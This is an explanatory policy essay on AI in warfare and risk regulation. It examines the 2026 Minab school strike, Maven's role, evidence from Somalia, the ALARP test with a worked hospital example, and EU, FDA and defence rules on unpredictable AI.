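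ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI in warfare, argues that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system is in use. It therefore recommends certification before the military awards a contract. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes an earlier Patriot accident in which long continuous operation made the system track incoming missiles less precisely. Better vigilance by the crew would not have corrected this software fault. Specialists knew about it and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

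The critics are right about tasks that leave a person no time or no independent way to check. Human sign-off on such decisions records who approved them but adds very little safety. Conditions were more favourable in the cardiology trial, where specialists could compare the AI's statements with the patient's test results. Most real uses probably fall between these two cases, and the job title "reviewer" doesn't show how much time or information a person has to check the AI's work.

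Planting errors could help an organisation find out whether its reviewers protect people from a particular system's mistakes. If reviewers catch 35 of 40, the organisation has fair evidence that they protect people from errors of that kind. If they catch only eight, it needs to change the workload, the information or the machine. An organisation that knows this and changes nothing is using its reviewers mainly to take the blame. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue similarly that if an armed force's standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers behind those orders.

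## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The US military's target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. Old data, unconnected software and hurried review all seem to have contributed. It is hard to say how much each mattered, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and much of the public account comes from anonymous officials.

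### The attack and the dead

The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the morning from satellite images, video and interviews. After bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, the school's staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Pupils were still waiting when missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound the school shared with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Video from that day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the attack.

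Just Security describes three strikes on the school, with the second hitting a prayer room where the principal had moved the children. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images that appear to show one direct hit, and the Associated Press could not verify the number of strikes. If several missiles hit the school with time between them, somebody might have been able to stop the later ones.

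Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Airwars' count is better documented because it is based on names.

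### A note in the wrong tool

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Just Security also reports that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, the walls were decorated in blue and pink, and the school had been online for years.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database, still listed the building as military. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the DIA's outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike. Two people briefed on the preliminary inquiry gave CNN this account, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Two sources also described out-of-date intelligence to Reuters (2026).

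At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the analyst recorded it in 2019, using a digital tool not linked to the official target database. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, and one of CNN's sources also mentioned a separate tool whose findings never reached the database. The three accounts agree, but the officials may all have learned this from the same inquiry.

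The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, the military's target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020, but this technical debt remained.

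The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. A letter from Senator Kaine's office likewise says the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. The letter cites public reporting for the analyst's warning, so it may not be independent evidence of the reviews either.

Old photographs probably don't fully explain this failure. The New York Times reported that the military's imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least three years, and an outdoor play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017. If an image was good enough for one analyst to spot the change, it should have been good enough for the reviewers. They may have checked only whether the building was still standing, or they may have seen a naval facility because the record led them to expect one. Nobody has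 publicly explained what the reviews involved.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The target software warned that the data was old. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated alerts to verify the intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), also citing CNN, reports that Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the ones that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They did not update the records for many lower-priority targets, including the school.

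If most Iranian records carried the same alert, commanders could have learned from it that some of their targets were probably wrong, but not that the school was one of them. That was still a good reason to check the targets, particularly buildings. A naval base will still be there tomorrow, so a day's delay matters much less than it would for a missile launcher, which may move within the hour.

Later checks may not have happened or may have relied on the same record. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts confirm the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM requested it. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would normally have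 checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and sent anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. Nobody has established whether they requested one here. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the DIA's classification would not have found the mistake.

The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office responsible for updating them, told the Associated Press that this work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. The Intercept (2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. But Bryant also said it was well known that the list was already out of date when he worked there. The cuts removed a chance to fix the list, but it's not clear the office would have reached this school in time.

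### Was AI to blame?

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program and can suggest targets and ways to hit them. It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the US had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

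Striking faster can increase the number of mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one record in 200 is wrong, an air force that strikes 1,000 targets will hit about five wrong ones, and one that strikes 13,000 will hit about 65. Speed also leaves less time for checking. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 analysts a full eight-hour day. The military had compiled much of its list over decades, so before the war ten analysts could have done the same work in two and a half weeks.

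In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for failing to notice changes in the images and for either missing public information about the school or not adding it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. He says that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but that people had chosen this fixed site in advance.

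Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) summarises the findings similarly. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality were to blame.

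These accounts are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and AI may then have helped other people act on it before anyone rechecked it. Just Security raises the possibility that software "laundered" the old classification by presenting it with unearned confidence. That would have encouraged automation bias in the reviewers. But no public evidence shows what Maven displayed about this building, or whether Claude processed its record.

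The strike could have happened without Maven. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But a slower campaign would have had a shorter target list for its first day, and a low-priority building might not have been on it. The September account deserves more weight here than the March one because it draws on a later stage of the inquiry, though both rely on unnamed officials. On present evidence, the main causes appear to be the outdated record and the decision to skip verification, and AI may have contributed by making the campaign's pace possible.

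### The unreleased inquiry

NPR reported on Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment in March found the US at fault and that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April. CENTCOM has held them since, and an official told Cohen this was because the failures went back years and needed more examination.

Cohen's sources also said that the military had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage review, in which analysts go through all the intelligence on a strike. The official replied that the formal investigation replaced that stage. According to the sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though American forces were still bombing Iran. If so, commanders choosing new targets from the same databases could not learn from the mistake.

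In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before 3 November. The Pentagon appears not to have released the findings by early December. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

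President Trump said in June that he didn't think the US was responsible, but conceded in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike. Chennamkulath's article links to a September report that UN-backed experts had cited possible American war crimes in Iran. Before CNN reported the bypassed alerts, Just Security wrote that a war-crimes conviction was unlikely if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. It argued that failing to verify such an old record could still have broken the legal duty to do everything feasible to check a target. The alerts strengthen the second argument because they suggest that commanders knew the records needed checking, though they don't show that anyone knew about the school.

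### Would a perfectly accurate model have helped?

The effect of a better model would have depended on what the model was for. A language model that summarised the DIA's record perfectly would still have described the site as a naval facility. A model that ranked targets perfectly from their records would have given this one the priority of a naval facility. Maven's image recognition has often been poor outside the conditions it was trained for, but identifying every truck and ship correctly would not have shown what the building was used for.

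A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates the same problem with a moving target. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes how Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If he was telling the truth, Maven's correct detection of the vehicle contributed to the deaths of two civilians.

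A model that classified a building's use from current images would have had a much better chance of recognising the school at Minab. Images from December 2025 show many people apparently playing in its yard. But the model's warning would have gone to an organisation that was already bypassing warnings. The table lists other points where someone might have prevented the strike.

| Stage | What might have stopped the strike | How it could still have failed |
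|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note, 2019 | A link that sends corrections to the target database | Nobody gets round to approving the correction |
| Later reviews | A reviewer who asks what the building is used for now and consults a second source | The reviewer trusts the old label |
| No-strike list | An automatic comparison of every target with an up-to-date list of schools | The list omits the school |
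| Alerts about old data | Software that keeps a fixed site off the strike list until someone verifies it | Commanders order staff to mark sites as verified |
| Last two days | Compulsory vetting with a new satellite image | Too few analysts for too many targets |
| After the first missile | A pause to look at the damage, if several missiles hit the school | The missiles arrive too close together |

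Blocking strikes on unverified buildings seems the strongest of these, because it would have worked even if nobody had suspected the building was a school. The commander could still have attacked the verified part of the base. The main drawback would have been a smaller first wave, which could give Iranian forces time to leave the remaining sites. That drawback is minor when the building left out is a low priority and its record is ten years old.

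### More AI as the remedy

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

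There is a good case for using AI to check target lists. The evidence about the school was public but scattered, and software can search maps, websites and business listings for 1,000 sites far faster than people can. Suppose five of the 1,000 records are wrong, and an AI check catches four of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. Analysts then have about 104 sites to examine instead of 1,000, and will find four of the five errors if they examine those sites properly. This could save many lives if nobody would otherwise have checked the list.

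Automation bias may lead reviewers to approve the fifth site as a target because the AI check did not flag it. The search will also work badly for a school that opened last month or has no website. Iran shut down its internet on the first day of the war, so information about recent changes may be scarcest once the fighting starts. If the AI check replaces a thorough human review, civilians could be less well protected.

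The changes also don't fix the original fault, because Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. An analyst may learn from Maven that a building is a school while the official record still lists it as a base, and any other program that reads the record will get the outdated entry. Someone has to correct the entry at its source, and CENTCOM should be able to count how many of Maven's flags have led to a correction.

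Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it. Adding AI won't help much if there are too few people to investigate what it flags. The military could test the new arrangement by planting errors in an exercise, such as labelling known schools as bases, but it has published no results from such a test.

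### Maven and civilian harm in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi, working with Airwars, looked for a longer record in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017 at an airbase used by American special forces. The developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. In an analysis published in November 2026, he reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and that he found no evidence that AI reduced it.

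This is useful evidence against any claim that Maven obviously made strikes safer, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret how many of its strikes used Maven's algorithms, so the argument rests on when the system arrived. Other changes at about the same time could also explain the increase, such as looser rules for commanders, a different kind of target or better recording of deaths. The number of strikes matters too. If 20 strikes kill 10 civilians and 50 later strikes kill 20, deaths have doubled but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. AI could still be partly responsible for the extra deaths if it allowed the military to carry out more strikes.

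A better comparison would need a record of which strikes used AI and what it contributed to each. The military may not have such a record. When Airwars asked about an earlier strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, CENTCOM replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of 85 strikes in which an official had said AI was used.

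## How much unpredictability is acceptable, and who decides?

The officers who bypassed the alerts about old target data before the Minab strike apparently decided that checking would take too long. Owners of factories and railways also have to decide when a safeguard costs too much, and British law requires them to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Taddeo and colleagues want to adapt this test to AI systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

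### The ALARP test

The test dates from a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the ruling. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may refuse a safeguard only after showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must therefore adopt a safeguard even when the sacrifice slightly outweighs the benefit, or when the evidence is unclear.

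The ALARP test applies to tolerable risks, the middle of three bands that HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Owners must reduce an unacceptable risk or stop running it, however much that costs. They may continue to run a tolerable risk only if it is ALARP. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that they rarely need to spend more on reducing it. In 2001 HSE put the upper limit of the tolerable band for members of the public at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the lower limit at 1 in a million. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

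In this example, which uses invented hospital figures, an AI assistant recommends one drug dose for each of 20,000 patients a year. The dose is dangerous for 20 of them, or 1 in 1,000. Nurses catch 18 of these errors. The other two doses reach patients, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being fatal. The hospital should therefore expect 0.2 deaths a year, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per patient, which is in the tolerable band.

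The hospital considers two safeguards. An automatic check against a second drug list would prevent 75% of the remaining deaths, and a pharmacist reviewing every dose would prevent 80%. The HSE guidance *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to subtract any savings to the owner from a safeguard's cost. The check costs £60,000 a year but saves £10,000 in other work, so its net cost is £50,000. The hospital values preventing a death at £2 million.

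| Safeguard | Net cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Value | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | £50,000 | 0.15 | £300,000 | 0.17 |
| Pharmacist, added after the check | £400,000 | 0.04 | £80,000 | 5 |
| Pharmacist, without the check | £400,000 | 0.16 | £320,000 | 1.25 |

The hospital must install the automatic check. Once it has, hiring the pharmacist would cost five times the value of the safety she adds, so the hospital can probably refuse to hire her, although the law sets no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. If the hospital had considered the pharmacist first, it would have had to hire her, because a cost of 1.25 times the benefit is plainly not grossly disproportionate. It would then have had to buy the check as well, since the check would still prevent 0.03 deaths a year, a benefit worth £60,000. Owners should therefore start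 with the cheapest effective safeguard.

### Assessing the team

The calculation assumed that nurses catch 18 of the 20 dangerous doses. If they are busy, or have come to trust the assistant, they might catch only ten. Expected deaths then rise from 0.2 to 1 a year, even though the AI has not changed. The pharmacist, added after the automatic check, would now prevent 0.2 deaths a year. That benefit is worth £400,000, the same as she costs, so the hospital could no longer refuse to hire her.

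This dependence on people is a good reason to assess the whole human-machine team, as Taddeo and colleagues recommend. Their eight recommendations for national security center on shared standards for how agencies put such teams together, certification of the AI's predictability, and audits of the teams. An auditor of the hospital would have to find out how many errors the nurses catch, and could measure this by planting errors. Taddeo and colleagues also want agencies to count unpredictability against using such a team at all, along with possible harm to human rights and democratic values. They would accept less risk for decisions with a greater impact.

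Taddeo and colleagues do not think an ALARP framework would be enough by itself to identify and reduce the risks. An owner can weigh only the risks it has thought of, and they argue that nobody can account for every source of error in an AI system. They therefore also call for further policy, guidance and training.

Secrecy adds another difficulty. If a factory owner calls a safeguard too expensive, an inspector or a court can disagree. Before the Minab strike, the officers who decided not to recheck the data were the same ones who would have lost time doing so. The Pentagon has not published its findings. An ALARP test would probably have made little difference in that case unless somebody outside the chain of command could enforce it.

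### When nobody knows the probability

The hospital also assumed that it knew how often the assistant recommends a dangerous dose. A learned system's error rate can be many times higher in use than in testing. If the hospital begins treating a kind of patient that the tests didn't include and the rate rises twentyfold, the risk becomes 1 in 5,000, which is unacceptable.

An owner can often choose safeguards without knowing the rate precisely. If the hospital treats any ratio above 3 as gross, it could refuse the automatic check only if the check prevented less than about £16,700 worth of deaths a year. That would mean the assistant caused no more than about 0.011 deaths a year without the check, one-eighteenth of the hospital's estimate. So to justify the check, the hospital needs to know only that it has not overestimated the danger by a factor of 18.

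Deciding whether to use the system at all is harder, because the hospital needs good evidence that the risk is below the upper limit. If nurses catch 90% of dangerous doses and 1 in 100 of those they miss is fatal, the assistant may recommend a dangerous dose to at most 1 patient in 100. About 300 independent tests without a failure would be good evidence that it meets this limit. If nobody checks the doses, the limit is 1 patient in 1,000, and the hospital needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. To show that the risk is broadly acceptable, it would need 100 times as many tests in each case.

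British regulators apply the three bands whether or not anyone can quantify the risk, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. An owner can also use recognised good practice to help show that a risk is ALARP, as HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* explains. This approach suits boilers, which engineers have been improving for generations, but owners of AI agents have much less good practice to follow. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* treats work without established good practice as unusual, and inspectors expect the owners of such work to demonstrate that the risk is ALARP.

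ALARP therefore seems usable for choosing among known safeguards, even when the probabilities are rough guesses. It is much weaker against a failure nobody has imagined, because nobody will propose a safeguard against it.

### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in regulated products and AI for a list of sensitive uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, names "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the rules address. It also postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports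 that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the company providing a system to reduce its risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and to test it against measures and probability thresholds that the company has set beforehand. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", though the article gives no figure for this. Its wording on design sounds stricter than ALARP, because the 1949 court held that "reasonably practicable" demands less than "physically possible". But the article also mentions an "appropriate balance", so regulators may well allow for cost.

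The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine where their data came from, what they assume it measures and what is missing. The data must also suit the place where the system will be used, so a company could not simply train a flood model on data from Houston and sell it for high-risk use in Germany. However, the article covers only training, validation and testing data, not reference data, so a provider would have to deal with an outdated drug file under its general duty to manage risk.

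The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since doctors trained to question AI still followed its faulty advice. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must usually confirm each match separately. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

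The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and to design it to perform consistently throughout its life. The drone analyst would not know from an accuracy figure alone that her model fails at night.

The European Commission's *Article 43*, which the 2026 law has since amended, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that even a new operating system can count as one if it may affect compliance. The rule could therefore catch some of the surprises that come from the software around a model. Systems that keep learning in use are allowed to change without a new assessment in ways that the provider specified and assessed in advance.

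The amended Act also gives companies a reason to avoid updates. If a company sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. It may therefore prefer to keep an old model with known faults.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can authorise some updates in advance. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

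A plan for a sepsis alarm might allow retraining on a hospital's own records if the new version catches at least as many cases on a fixed test. If the plan did not include children, using the alarm for them would need a separate application. Such a plan is better than approving one frozen version or leaving every update to the manufacturer. But a new version could pass the test and still fail on patients for whom nurses had learned to trust the old one, so a good plan would also set a minimum for backward compatibility. The manufacturer also can't plan for a paging program it doesn't know about.

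The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Pentagon's rules for weapons are in Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive covers weapons, so software such as Maven, which suggests targets to people, seems to fall largely outside it. The UK Ministry of Defence published a policy for all its AI in 2022 and more detailed instructions, JSP 936, in November 2024.

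| Rules | Testing | Data | Human oversight | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Against thresholds set beforehand | Representative, with gaps identified | People can override and stop the system | New assessment if substantial |
| FDA change-control plan | Agreed tests for each planned change | Agreed practices for new data | Manufacturer informs users of changes | No new application if within the plan |
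| Pentagon directive (2023) | Realistic conditions and enemies who adapt | Sources that staff can audit | "Appropriate" human judgement over force | Retesting |
| UK defence policy (2022) | Performance within set limits | Active steps against unintended bias | Involvement suited to the context | Regular review as systems learn or move to new settings |

These rules differ most in who makes the final judgement. The FDA decides whether to accept a manufacturer's plan. For most of the EU's listed uses, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems without review by an independent body. In the two defence ministries, the organisation that wants the system also approves it.

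### Banning what nobody can foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross would take some of these decisions away from defence ministries. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended limiting the targets, area and duration of the rest. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the civilian harm an attack may cause against its military advantage. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit can't do either, even if the weapon has a good average record.

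ALARP leaves room for such a ban, because it treats some risks as too serious to permit whatever their benefits. People disagree about whether unpredictability alone puts a weapon in that category. Opponents can point out that "sufficiently" has no agreed measure, and that the Red Cross itself considers every autonomous system somewhat unpredictable. Predictability also depends on where and for how long a weapon operates, so a ban would have to cover particular uses as well as particular machines, which would make it harder to verify. A ban also would not have prevented the Minab strike, since people had chosen that site in advance.

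The Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but a UN arms conference in Geneva ended in November without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a watered-down agreement that left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. For now, each government decides how much unpredictability to accept in its own weapons, within the existing laws of war.

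### Comparing machines with people

One view is that a machine should only have to do better than the people it replaces, because people are unpredictable too. On this view, demanding more leads to avoidable deaths. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that they had reported as descending, although their ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Or suppose doctors miss 20% of sepsis cases and an AI system would miss 15%. A hospital that rejects the system because nobody can predict which cases it will miss ends up missing five more of every 100 cases, and nobody can predict which ones the doctors will miss either.

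This is a powerful argument against comparing machines with perfection. But average error rates don't show how errors cluster. In a hypothetical group of 100 hospitals, the doctors at each hospital make ten serious errors a year between them, or 1,000 across the group, spread over time. A shared AI system might make 700, with 500 of them in the week after a faulty update. The system is safer on average, but the hospitals may not have enough staff to deal with 500 errors in one week.

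The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. In the Air Force's planning experiment, the staff faced unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress, which probably lowered their scores. If a doctor will still make the final decision, the hospital should compare doctors using the AI with doctors working alone, and with the AI alone if that is a real option. Matching human performance seems a sensible minimum for a system that replaces people, but it doesn't show that an organisation could cope with the system's failures.

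### Asking for more reliability as autonomy grows

Rabanser and colleagues offer a third approach, in which an agent must be more reliable the more it does without supervision. They would accept some unpredictable failures in an assistant that they would not accept in an autonomous system. Suppose a hospital can tolerate uncorrected errors in 2% of cases. If a reviewer catches 80% of the machine's errors, the machine can be wrong in 10% of cases. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the machine can be wrong in just under 3% of cases, not much more than the 2% allowed without a reviewer.

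An organisation could evade this rule by calling a system an assistant while its staff approve everything the system produces. Regulators should therefore base the required reliability on the share of errors that reviewers catch in tests under a normal workload. They also need to consider whether anyone can undo a mistake, since a supervised system can still do permanent harm.

With those additions, this rule seems the most workable for most uses. A hospital can begin with close supervision, relax it as evidence accumulates, and tighten it again after a major update. The rule would be much harder to apply to a weapon that acts too fast for anyone to intervene and whose mistakes kill people. Such a weapon might need to be more reliable than any affordable number of tests could show, in which case the rule would forbid it, as the Red Cross recommends.
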